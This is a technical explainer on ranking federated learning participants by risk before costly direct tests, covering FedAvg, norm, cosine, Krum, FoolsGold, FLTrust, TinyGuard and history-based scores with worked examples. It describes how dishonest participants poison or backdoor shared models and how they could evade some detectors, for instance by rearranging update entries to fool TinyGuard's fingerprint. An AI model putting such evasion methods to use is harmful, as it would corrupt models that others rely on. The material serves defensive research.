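# Risk scoring of federated learning participants before direct testing

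## What the coordinator sees and why it ranks participants before testing them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each participant, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, the coordinator. The coordinator combines the results into a new shared model and sends that out again. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists some of its uses since then: next-word prediction on Android phones, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, models that hospitals train jointly on medical records, and fraud detection across banks.

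Because the data never leave their owners, the coordinator cannot see how a participant produced its result. The participant may have trained as instructed, trained on corrupted data, or made the numbers up. A direct test, which actively checks one participant by, for example, rerunning part of its training, can often show which of these happened, but it takes time and computing power. The coordinator can therefore first compute a risk score for every participant from the submitted results and anything that arrives with them. The score ranks participants by how much they warrant a test. A high score is a reason to look more closely at a participant, but it doesn't prove that the participant did anything wrong.

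### One training round

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Daly, Eichner and colleagues still count it and its variants among the most popular algorithms in real deployments.

A round begins when the coordinator picks a set of participants, $S_t$. In the Google phone system that Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues describe in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), tens of thousands of devices may announce themselves within a time window, and the coordinator typically takes a few hundred. It sends each one the current model parameters, $w_t$, and instructions for training. Participant $k$ then splits its $n_k$ training examples into small batches and, for each batch $b$, takes a short step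 that lowers the error on that batch:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. After one or more passes over its data the participant returns its own version of the parameters, $w^k_{t+1}$. Phones that miss the deadline drop out of the round. The coordinator averages the rest, giving more weight to participants with more examples:

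$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Participant $k$'s update is the change it made, $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. Since the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, the same rule can be written as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k (n_k/n)\,\Delta_k$.

Suppose three participants hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates to a single parameter are +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. Weighted by example count, the updates move the parameter by 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.01, so the largest participant outweighs the other two combined. But the coordinator cannot count the examples itself and has to trust the $n_k$ each participant reports. If the largest participant claims 6,000 examples instead of 600, its weight rises from 60% to about 94%. Plain FedAvg also doesn't limit the size of an update, so a participant that multiplies its update by ten has ten times the effect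 on the model.

### What arrives and what stays hidden

The update is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model. The coordinator can measure its length and direction and compare it with other updates. The coordinator also has metadata: the sample count, the loss the participant reports, the arrival time, the file format, and the record of earlier rounds. The more detailed logs that Bonawitz and colleagues describe cover how long training ran, how much memory it used, which errors occurred, the phone model and software version, and the step at which a device failed. Google used these logs in aggregate, without personally identifying information, to find faults rather than to rate individual phones, but a coordinator could collect similar data.

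The coordinator measures some of this information and relies on the participant to report the rest. A dishonest participant can simply invent a sample count or a loss, but it can change its arrival time only by sending its update earlier or later. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* that a participant may also lie before training starts, exaggerating its computing power or its data to get selected.

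The coordinator cannot see the training examples, their labels, the steps that turned raw records into training data, or the training itself. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *OPFL* that a participant can skip the computation, resend an old result or fabricate a new one, and that a server that sees only the submitted update will struggle to tell this from honest work. The coordinator may not know who the participants are, either. Phones joined Google's system anonymously, and the coordinator relied on an Android feature that helps confirm that a device and its software are genuine. This feature does not stop someone from feeding bad data to a genuine phone.

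Some systems show the coordinator even less. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, reveals only the sum of many updates. In Google's newest system, the operator sees no individual contribution.

### Dishonest, faulty and unusual participants

An odd-looking update can come from a dishonest participant that deliberately submits harmful or fabricated results. Many papers use the word "Byzantine", a distributed computing term for a machine that may send anything, whether it is broken or hostile.

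Participants can cause failures without malice. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the examples of software that inverts the pixels of every image before training, a low-resolution camera, and a user who accidentally marks a recommendation as irrelevant. It describes such failures as generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common.

An unusual honest participant follows the rules and has no fault, but its data is unlike most others' data. A clinic that treats one rare disease is an example. The same survey warns that a defence that discards updates far from the middle may mistake such participants for noise. A coordinator would want to remove a dishonest participant, get a faulty one repaired, and keep an unusual honest one, whose data may not be available anywhere else. However, the coordinator often cannot tell from the update alone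 which kind of participant sent it.

Dishonest participants can do two main kinds of harm. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. In the survey's example, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars so that the model learns to label them as birds. The finished model labels ordinary pictures correctly, but anyone can make it call a green car a bird by adding the mark to the picture. Some backdoors need no mark, and the model mislabels every green car.

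Backdoors are harder for risk scoring to detect, because overall accuracy stays high and the updates can look normal. The survey cites experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues in which attackers who controlled 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detectors on the server. Their updates looked largely like honest ones, so a ranking based on how updates look can miss such attackers.

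### What a direct test costs

One direct test is easy to state. The coordinator copies the model, applies a single participant's update to it at reduced strength $\beta$, and compares the loss on some data $D$ before and after:

$$\text{score}_k = L(w_t, D) - L(w_t + \beta \Delta_k, D)$$

If a participant's update lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.48, the participant scores 0.02. An update that makes the model worse scores below zero. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, built this test into Gauntlet, a scheme for training a language model with unvetted volunteers. They could run it on only 5 participants a round, while the model took in updates from the 15 best-rated. A larger group got only quick checks, such as whether the update had arrived on time and in the right format. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports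 a follow-up run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model. It again used quick checks on everyone and loss tests on a subset.

Gauntlet is a precedent for rationing tests, but not quite for ranking participants by risk, because it chose the 5 participants to test at random. It always had suitable test data because the training text was public and the system assigned it. A federated coordinator usually lacks this advantage. It needs its own data set that resembles what participants hold, and it may not have one for a participant with rare data.

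The computation needed for such tests grows with the number of participants tested and the size of the test set, according to the analysis in *VARS-FL* (2026). With 5,000 test examples, testing 1,000 participants takes five million predictions a round, compared with 250,000 for 50 participants.

Rerunning a participant's training takes far longer, because the data must stay private during the rerun. Su and colleagues do it with secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute jointly on data that none of them can read. In a trial with five participants and LeNet, a small image classifier, auditing 1% of the training steps made verification and aggregation about 98.6 times faster than full verification by the same method. The most that auditing 1% of the steps could achieve is a hundredfold speedup, so almost all of the time in full verification went to the reruns.

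Some checks take much less computation. Janardhan, S and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, recomputed fairness and other measures for all ten participants in every round of a small prototype. The extra processing took 173.67 milliseconds a round, about 45 times the 3.82 milliseconds for plain FedAvg. At that speed, ten hospitals training a small model can probably test every participant without ranking them first. Ranking is worthwhile when there are many participants, the model is large, or the tests have to work around private data.

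### Three uses of a score

Papers in this field use similar scores to decide whom to test, to reduce a participant's weight in the average, or to exclude a participant outright. Authors do not always distinguish these uses, but the difference matters a good deal to an honest participant with a high score. A test can clear that participant, while a reduced weight or an exclusion takes effect without anyone checking whether the suspicion was correct.

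*FLARE* (2025) sets each participant's weight by a reputation score. Part of the score penalises participants that rarely take part or whose response times vary a lot, so an honest participant using a phone on a poor connection can lose influence over the model. In *FairEquityFL*, Islam and colleagues (2025) use the change in accuracy or loss as a score and temporarily suspend participants once it reaches a set threshold, without a separate test. They concede that this makes the opportunity to participate less equal, but accept it for the sake of performance and security.

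Janardhan and colleagues distinguish more carefully than most between accepting, down-weighting and quarantining a participant. They state that a high anomaly score does not prove malice, since it can have innocent causes such as unusual local data. One anomalous round therefore leads only to monitoring and a lower weight, but two in a row lead to quarantine, so the score again excludes a participant by itself. A repeated anomaly is good evidence against a passing glitch but much weaker evidence of dishonesty, because a participant with unusual data will usually have unusual data in the next round too.

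### Heterogeneity and the Dirichlet parameter

Differences between participants' data are called heterogeneity, or "non-IID" data. IID stands for independent and identically distributed, which roughly describes data dealt out to participants at random. Real participants' data is not distributed this way. In *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) list the ways participants' data can differ: the mix of labels, the kind of input, the relation between input and label, and the amount of data. They note that under strong heterogeneity, honest updates may look like outliers even when there is no attacker.

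Researchers usually simulate this by splitting a public data set unevenly. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) describes a common recipe. For each simulated participant, the experimenter draws a set of class proportions $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions that add up to one:

$$q \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

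The vector $p$ is the overall mix of classes, and $\alpha$ controls how closely each participant's mix follows it. Lowering $\alpha$ makes each participant's data more skewed, until each holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. All participants have the same mix as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

With ten equally common classes, the chance that two random examples from one participant share a class is $0.1 + 0.9/(\alpha+1)$. This is 92% at $\alpha = 0.1$, 55% at $\alpha = 1$ and 18% at $\alpha = 10$, compared with 10% when participants have identical class distributions. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) treats values of 0.1 and below as extreme and values from about 0.3 to 1 as medium. Values from different papers may not be comparable, because another common convention sets every parameter of the distribution to $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha p$. With ten classes,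 0.1 under that convention is as skewed as 1 under the formula above.

The recipe is also a limited model of real populations. It varies only the mix of labels across participants. At small $\alpha$, every participant is unusual in a different way, whereas a real population may well have a large ordinary majority and a small group that differs from it.

### An example population

In an invented population of that second kind, 1,000 participants all return an update in a given round. Twenty are dishonest, 900 are honest with ordinary data, and 80 are honest with unusual data. The coordinator can run at most 50 direct tests a round.

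The base rate, the share of participants who are dishonest, is thus 2%. Many attack papers assume a far higher rate. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticises assumptions of 20% to 50% on the grounds that breaking into devices in bulk is costly. In one of its examples, the coordinator picks 10 of 100 participants at random each round, and an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to be nearly certain of getting at least four of the ten places. A low base rate seems more realistic for a large population of phones, though perhaps not for a handful of companies.

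Fifty random tests would reach one dishonest participant on average. A perfect ranking would reach all 20 dishonest participants with 30 tests left over. A ranking based only on how unusual each update looked could do worse than random testing, because if the 80 honest participants with unusual data ranked highest, they would use up all 50 tests and the coordinator would catch nobody.

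## Scores computed from the updates of a single round

The simplest risk scores need only the updates that arrive in one round. The coordinator measures how long each update is, which way it points or how far it lies from the others, and ranks the participants by the result. Each of these statistics catches some kinds of misbehaviour and misses others, and a model with only two parameters is enough to show this. Suppose five participants send these updates:

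$$A=(3,4),\quad B=(4,3),\quad C=(4,4),\quad D=(12,16),\quad E=(-4,-4)$$

A, B and C are honest. D computed an honest update of (3, 4) and then multiplied it by four to gain influence. E computed (4, 4) and reversed its sign, which pushes the model away from what the honest participants are learning.

### Length

The length of an update, or its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

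$$\|\Delta_k\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \Delta_{k,j}^2}$$

A and B have a norm of 5, C and E have 5.66, and D has 20. The coordinator can turn each participant's norm into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between that norm and the average. *Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (HaghighiFard and Coleri, 2025) uses z-scores to catch vehicles that add random noise to their updates. Its system blocks a vehicle with an extreme z-score for a set period without testing it.

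In a small group, a very long update lowers its own z-score by inflating the average and the standard deviation. The five norms average 8.26 with a standard deviation of 5.88, which gives D a z-score of only 2.00, although its update is about four times as long as anyone else's. An even longer update would barely raise that score, because among $N$ participants no z-score can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$. A coordinator that flags only z-scores above 3 could therefore never flag anyone in a group of ten or fewer.

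Medians solve this problem:

$$z_k = \frac{\|\Delta_k\| - \text{median}_j\,\|\Delta_j\|}{\text{MAD}}$$

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the norms from their median. In the example, the median is 5.66 and the MAD is 0.66, so D scores 21.8.

E scores exactly 0. Reversing an update's sign leaves its norm unchanged, as Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, so the norm reveals a sign-flipper only if it also rescales its update. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) nevertheless presents deviation from the median norm as a way to catch both scaled and sign-flipped updates. An attacker can also shrink any harmful update to an ordinary norm, though the attacker then has no more influence on the model than an ordinary participant with the same weight.

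The same median-based score works for quantities other than the norm. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) measures how differently each participant's model organises its inputs compared with the shared model, then applies a robust z-score to that difference. The experimenters added noise, rotation or blur to the data of one participant in ten. That participant consistently scored well above the rest because its data was unusual, although it had not attacked anything.

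### Direction

Cosine similarity compares the direction of an update with that of a central update $c$, such as the mean or the median of all updates:

$$\cos(\Delta_k, c) = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot c}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|c\|}$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely the direction of a participant's update matches that of a reference update. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, so a low value means a high risk. HaghighiFard and Coleri use the mean update as the reference to catch participants that train to raise the loss instead of lowering it.

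The median update in the example is (4, 4), taking the middle value of each coordinate separately. The cosine with this median is 1 for C, 0.99 for A, B and D, and −1 for E. D has exactly the same cosine as A because its update is A's multiplied by four, which does not change the direction. The cosine therefore identifies E but not D, which is the reverse of the result from the norm.

Scoring both length and direction can still miss an attacker whose update has an ordinary length and a nearly ordinary direction. Even an update with a cosine of 0.9 to the centre has a perpendicular component 44% as long as the whole update. In a model with millions of parameters, that component could carry a backdoor in a great many directions.

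### Why the centre should be a median

A cosine score is reliable only if the central update it is measured against is reliable, and dishonest participants help determine the mean. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single dishonest participant can move any weighted average to any value it chooses. For an unweighted mean, a participant that knows the other updates can do this by submitting its target multiplied by the number of participants, minus the sum of the other updates.

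Suppose D wants the mean to be (−4, −4). The other four updates add up to (7, 7), so D sends

$$5\cdot(-4,-4) - (7,7) = (-27,-27)$$

The mean is now identical to E's update. E and D both get a cosine of 1, while A, B and C get between −0.99 and −1. The ranking is reversed, so the coordinator would use its tests on the honest participants.

The median hardly moves. In each coordinate the five values are −27, −4, 3, 4 and 4, so the median update is (3, 3). A, B and C have cosines of at least 0.99 with this update, and D and E have cosines of −1. Replacing −27 with −27 million would not change the median. As long as most participants are honest, the median in each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values.

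Dishonest participants can still move the median within the range of the honest updates, as D did from (4, 4) to (3, 3), and that range is wide when participants' data differ a lot. If dishonest participants are in the majority, they control the median.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Blanchard and colleagues also proposed Krum, a rule that scores each update by its distance to its closest neighbours. The coordinator assumes that at most $f$ of the $N$ participants are dishonest and adds up squared distances:

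$$s_k = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k} \|\Delta_k - \Delta_j\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k$ contains the $N-f-2$ updates closest to participant $k$'s. Leaving the most distant updates out of the sum prevents the trick from the previous example, in which one dishonest participant moves the centre away from the honest updates and another submits an update at the new centre.

With $f=1$, each of the five participants has two neighbours. A is at a squared distance of 1 from C and 2 from B, so it scores 3. D's closest neighbours are C, at 208, and A, at 225, so it scores 433.

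| Participant | Update | Norm | Cosine to median | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5.00 | 0.99 | 3 |
| B | (4, 3) | 5.00 | 0.99 | 3 |
| C | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 1.00 | 2 |
| D | (12, 16) | 20.00 | 0.99 | 433 |
| E | (−4, −4) | 5.66 | −1.00 | 226 |

The three statistics rank the participants differently. The norm ranks D first and ties E with the honest C. The cosine ranks E first and ties D with A and B. The neighbour score ranks D first and E second, so a coordinator with two tests would catch both. This score would also give a high rank to an honest participant whose rare data led it to send (−4, −4).

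Krum used only the update with the lowest score and was not meant for choosing whom to test. Blanchard and colleagues proved that it works if $2f+2<N$, provided that honest updates are random draws from the same distribution and do not vary too much. A later variant in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) discards the $f$ most distant updates instead of $f+1$ and tolerates any $f$ below $N/2$. Its guarantee limits the error to the spread of the honest updates times $6(1+f/(N-2f))$. With 100 participants, this factor is 6.75 if 10 are dishonest and 153 if 49 are, so the guarantee is weak when $f$ is close to $N/2$.

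Neighbour distances also take a lot of computation. A thousand participants form 499,500 pairs of updates, and the coordinator has to compare all the parameters in each pair. Comparing each update with a single centre takes a thousand comparisons.

A more serious weakness is that colluding participants can lower each other's scores by submitting similar updates. If D copied E's update, E's score would fall from 226 to 113. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) tested Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates, on participants with very different data. Multi-Krum removed honest participants when their updates varied more than those of the colluders. An attacker that knows the rule can do even more damage. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) tested an attack designed against Krum on a handwritten-digit task with 20% dishonest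 participants, and the model's error rose from 10% to 90%.

### Distance in units of ordinary variation

Plain distance treats every number alike, even though some parts of an update vary much more than others among honest participants. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. In its simplest form, with a diagonal covariance matrix, it divides each deviation by the usual spread of that feature:

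$$d_k = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(x_{k,j}-m_j)^2}{s_j^2}}$$

The feature $x_{k,j}$ might be a single parameter or the norm of one layer, $m_j$ is its centre across participants, and $s_j$ is its standard deviation. A deviation of 0.1 therefore counts for more in a layer that varies little than in one that varies a lot. The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) can replace $m_j$ and $s_j$ to keep outliers from inflating the scale.

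The diagonal form ignores correlations, so it misses unusual combinations of values. Suppose the norms of two layers have a correlation of 0.9. A participant 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other gets a diagonal distance of 2.12, the same as a participant 1.5 above on both. With the full covariance matrix, the distance is 6.71 for the mismatched participant and 1.54 for the matched one.

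However, the full matrix needs far more data. With 3,000 features it has nine million entries, and updates from 50 participants are too few to make it invertible. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) uses the full form on fragments of updates, after subtracting the mean update to bring out the differences. The full matrix may be practical for a handful of summary features, but the diagonal form is the realistic choice for anything larger.

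### Clusters

The statistics so far compare each participant with one centre or a few neighbours, while clustering groups the updates. In *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* (2021), the coordinator clusters the updates every round and compares the clusters. If two clusters are similar enough, it treats all participants as benign. The method is based on a simulation with 50 participants, in which 34% were faulty or malicious and their updates formed recognisable patterns.

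The survey *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a variant that first uses principal component analysis to project the updates onto the few directions in which they vary most. Honest and malicious updates may be easier to separate along those directions.

The coordinator could rank participants by their distance from the centre of the largest cluster. This should work well against a sizeable group of attackers who all do roughly the same thing. It works less well against a lone attacker, who may not form a cluster, and it fails if fake accounts make up the largest cluster. The coordinator also can't tell from the distance why a group is different. In the invented population of 1,000, the 80 honest participants with unusual data could easily form the most distant cluster if their data were unusual in the same way.

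### Excessive similarity

A single attacker can open many accounts, known as sybils, and have them all push the model in the same direction. Their updates then resemble each other, and a neighbour score rewards exactly this. FoolsGold, the method that Fung and colleagues proposed, turns the logic around and treats high similarity as suspicious:

$$v_k = \max_{j \neq k}\, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_j)$$

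The full FoolsGold method compares the sums of each participant's updates over many rounds, but the main experiments left this history out. FoolsGold uses the similarities to reduce participants' influence, starting from a weight of $1-v_k$, and does not test any participants.

An honest participant may happen to resemble a sybil, so FoolsGold includes a "pardoning" step. Let $v_k$ be participant $k$'s maximum similarity to any other participant. If $v_j > v_k$, the method multiplies the similarity between $j$ and $k$ by $v_k/v_j$ when scoring $k$, but leaves it unchanged when scoring $j$. For example, if an honest participant's closest match is a sybil at 0.40, and the sybil's own closest match is at 0.98, the honest participant's similarity to the sybil is reduced to 0.16.

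In the FoolsGold experiments, ten honest participants each held images of one digit, and an attacker tried to make the model classify 1s as 7s. With ordinary averaging, one dishonest participant succeeded for 35.9% of the 1s, and two succeeded for 96.2%, because they outnumbered the only honest participant that held 1s. FoolsGold stopped the attack even when 990 sybils controlled by the attacker faced 10 honest participants, a setting in which methods that assume an honest majority can't be relied on.

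It did worst against a single attacker, whose updates have no other attacker's to resemble. It also penalised an honest participant in one experiment on network-intrusion data. Attackers can try to disguise their similarity by adding a random vector to one sybil's update and subtracting it from another's. This makes the two updates look less alike without changing their sum.

FoolsGold can work even when honest participants hold similar data. In tests with five sybils and ten honest participants, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even when the honest participants drew their data from the same mix, because random differences in their training batches kept their updates sufficiently different. FoolsGold would be of little use in the five-participant example, however, since the honest A and C have a similarity of 0.99. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also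 criticizes the method's computing and memory demands, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of participants and all their models must be stored.

### Comparison with a trusted reference

All the scores above compare participants only with each other, so a large enough group of attackers can define what looks normal. Cao and colleagues give the coordinator a standard of its own. In FLTrust, it collects a small clean data set, about 100 examples by default, and trains on it each round just as a participant would. This produces a reference update $g_0$, and each participant gets a trust score:

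$$TS_k = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_k, g_0)\bigr)$$

The coordinator also rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and then averages them, weighted by trust score. In the example, a reference update of (2, 2) would give E a trust score of 0. D would keep a score of 0.99, but rescaling would make its update identical to A's, so multiplying by four would not increase D's influence on the average.

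On a digit task with moderately skewed data and 20% dishonest participants, FLTrust's error was between 5% and 6% under every attack tested, compared with 4% for FedAvg without an attack. With identically distributed data, its error was still 4% when 60% of participants were dishonest. A model trained only on the 100 examples had an error of 21%, which suggests that they are enough to show roughly the direction of a good update even though they are too few to learn the task from.

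A coordinator using this formula to choose whom to test should rank participants by the unclipped cosine. Setting negative cosines to zero makes sense when the score is a weight, because it removes those updates from the average without a test. But it also gives participants at −0.1 and −0.9 the same score, and a ranking matters most among participants with negative cosines. Computing the reference takes one extra training run per round, however many participants there are, so it requires much less computation than testing everyone.

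FLTrust's main weakness is its reference data. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works as long as these data do not differ too much from the participants' data overall. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested it under harder conditions, with strongly skewed image data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1) and half the participants sending random noise. FLTrust's accuracy fell from 74.0% without an attack to 34.4%.

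In FL-OA, a recent version of the same idea, an outside organisation holds the reference data and audits the updates for the coordinator. Its accuracy in the same test fell only from 79.5% to 63.0%. When 70% of participants flipped half the signs in their updates, its accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 15.7% for plain averaging.

The score is only partly responsible for FL-OA's results, because FL-OA also changes how participants train so that honest updates resemble each other more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes accuracy an imperfect measure of the defence. Removing these training changes lowered accuracy from 39.4% to 29.3% on a harder image task with skewed data and half the participants sending noise.

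The reference data were also fairly favourable, because they came from the same pool as the participants' data, whereas a real auditor would have to find its own. They were not balanced, though, and in one example the auditor held 382 images, 79% of them from one class. Outsourcing the audit also reduces privacy, because a second organisation sees every update.

### Scoring summaries instead of raw parameters

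Comparing all of a modern model's millions or billions of parameters is slow and can make a score less informative. Zhang and colleagues show that as the number of dimensions grows, the gap between the largest and smallest distances shrinks relative to the distances themselves. If updates differed only by independent random noise, squared distances would typically vary by a fraction $\sqrt{2/d}$ of their average, where $d$ is the number of parameters. This fraction is 100% for two parameters and about 0.03% for 20 million. Real updates have more structure, but a harmful change to a few thousand parameters can still be hard to detect among the noise in the rest.

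One remedy is to score only part of the model. FoolsGold looks only at the output layer of deep networks, where parameters bear most directly on predictions, even for a network of 128 million parameters. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, take 3,000 random values from the last convolutional layer of an image model. They feed these to an autoencoder, a small network that has learned to compress and reconstruct earlier participants' values. A participant whose values it reconstructs badly gets a high anomaly score:

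$$A_k = \frac{1+\text{Err}_k}{1+\min_j \text{Err}_j}$$

If the smallest error is 0.2, a participant with an error of 2.0 scores 2.5. Without any test, the score then reduces that participant's weight or, in a second version, excludes the participant. Random sampling is fast but can miss an attack that alters few parameters. If an attacker alters 1,000 of a million parameters, a sample of 3,000 contains about three of the altered ones.

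FL-OA instead ranks each participant's parameters by their size plus their relative deviation from the median size at that position, and computes the cosine on only the top 30%. In the noise experiment with skewed data, this gave an accuracy of 39.4%, compared with 35.6% when it scored all parameters. But with a larger network and a different attack, scoring 30% did slightly worse than scoring all of them.

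TinyGuard, which Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour (2026), in *TinyGuard*, propose, compresses each update into a short "fingerprint" of summary statistics:

- the norm, the sum of absolute values and the largest absolute value;
- each layer's norm as a share of the total;
- the mean, variance and skewness (lopsidedness) of the entries;
- the share of entries that are almost zero;
- the share of the total size that sits in the few largest entries.

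The coordinator takes the median fingerprint, measures each participant's distance from it and converts the distances into robust z-scores. It drops every participant whose score is above a cut-off, without testing them.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of participants, not its square. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that this matters little for small models, where the total run time is sometimes similar to Krum's. Their experiments took 1,003 seconds with 50 participants, 3,166 with 100 and 4,146 with 150, which is too irregular to confirm proportional growth. The expected advantage for billion-parameter models has not been tested, since the largest model in the experiments had 22 million parameters and participants sent updates for only 220,000 of them.

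When 20% of participants were dishonest, TinyGuard averaged 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits across four attacks, compared with 75.8% for Krum and 95.9% for the trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values of each parameter before averaging. On the largest model, TinyGuard's accuracy was 69.9%, slightly below the trimmed mean's 70.4%.

How well it detects dishonest participants is much less clear. Mahdavi and colleagues report a "detection precision" of about 0.80 but do not define it. In these experiments, 20% of the participants were dishonest. If the figure is the share of flagged participants that are dishonest, it is a good result. If it is the share of accepted participants that are honest, a filter that accepted everyone would do equally well. The figure also stays at 0.80 when the cut-off parameter rises from 2.5 to 10, which is suspicious because a much higher cut-off should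 normally change who gets flagged. The paper gives neither the share of dishonest participants caught nor the false positive rate, either of which would help to settle the question.

The fingerprint has two weaknesses. First, the distance formula adds the features without rescaling them, so large ones dominate. If 220,000 entries have an average absolute value of 0.001, their absolute values sum to 220, while a layer's share of the norm can never exceed 1. A diagonal Mahalanobis distance would correct this. Second, a pure sign flip changes only two features, the mean and the skewness.

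Mahdavi and colleagues also tested an attacker that imitates an honest fingerprint. The cosine between its update and its intended harmful direction dropped from 0.33 to 0.07, and they conclude that an attack cannot be both stealthy and effective. This seems too strong, because none of the features depends on the order of the entries within a layer. An attacker could compute an honest update and rearrange the entries within each layer to follow a harmful direction as closely as possible, without changing the fingerprint.

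## Scores computed from a participant's history

Participants train on small random batches, so an honest participant that repeated the same round would send a somewhat different update. If a dishonest participant's deviation is smaller than this variation, no statistic from that round will reliably detect it. A coordinator that can link each update to its sender can instead add up the evidence over many rounds.

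### What repetition adds

Suppose honest updates vary randomly around a common centre, with a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and a dishonest participant adds a push of 0.3 in that direction every round. Over $t$ rounds, the random variation adds up to only about $\sqrt{t}$ because the ups and downs partly cancel, while the push adds up to $0.3t$. The push is therefore 0.3 times as large as the random variation after one round and 3 times as large after 100 rounds.

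*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes SafeguardSGD, a defence in which the coordinator sums each participant's updates over a window of rounds and removes participants whose sums are too far from a central one, without testing them. In one experiment, four of ten participants shifted their updates by 0.3 standard deviations. Defences that used only one round of updates at a time, including Krum and the median, produced an image classifier that was 21% to 33% accurate. SafeguardSGD caught all four attackers and reached about 92%, which matches training on the honest participants alone. It caught none of the participants that trained on flipped labels or sent outdated updates, but these did no visible damage to accuracy.

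Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that some use of history is necessary. If a method's result does not depend on which participant sent which update, its error never disappears on some training problems, however many rounds it runs. The remaining error is at least proportional to the share of dishonest participants and to the variance of honest updates.

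Both papers assume that all participants draw their data from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, an honest participant with unusual data may deviate from the group in the same direction every round. Its summed deviation then also grows in proportion to $t$, making it look worse over time. Comparing participants with their own past, as FLDetector and FLANDERS do, partly avoids this problem.

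### Moving averages

The simplest way to use history is to average a participant's scores, with more weight on recent rounds. An exponential moving average does this with one stored number per participant:

$$R_k^t = (1-\rho)\,R_k^{t-1} + \rho\, s_k^t$$

Here $s_k^t$ is participant $k$'s score in round $t$, and $\rho$ is the weight of the newest score. With $\rho = 0.2$, a score loses about half its weight in three rounds. If a participant's scores vary independently from round to round, the standard deviation of the average is a third that of a single score. A smaller $\rho$ would remove more noise but make the average respond more slowly to changes.

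Suppose an ordinary honest score is 1, and an honest and a dishonest participant both start with an average of 1. The honest participant has one bad round, perhaps because of a corrupted batch, and scores 6. The dishonest participant scores 2.5 every round.

| Round | Honest, score | Honest, average | Dishonest, score | Dishonest, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 1.54 |
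| 3 | 6 | 2.00 | 2.5 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.80 | 2.5 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.5 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.21 | 2.5 | 2.34 |

The honest participant ranks higher in round 3 on either measure, but from round 4 onward the dishonest one has the higher average. Averaging helps more in a large population, where some honest participant is always having a bad round. If each of the 980 honest participants in the invented population had a 5% chance of scoring 6 in any round, about 49 would outrank this dishonest participant on single-round scores, nearly enough to use up all 50 tests. Only about 14 would outrank it on average scores in round 10.

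Karimireddy and colleagues average the updates instead of the scores. Each participant averages its own updates over time and sends the result. Random differences in direction then cancel out, which distances cannot do because they are never negative. A coordinator could compute the averages itself, but for 1,000 participants and a model with 20 million parameters, it would have to store 20 billion numbers instead of 1,000.

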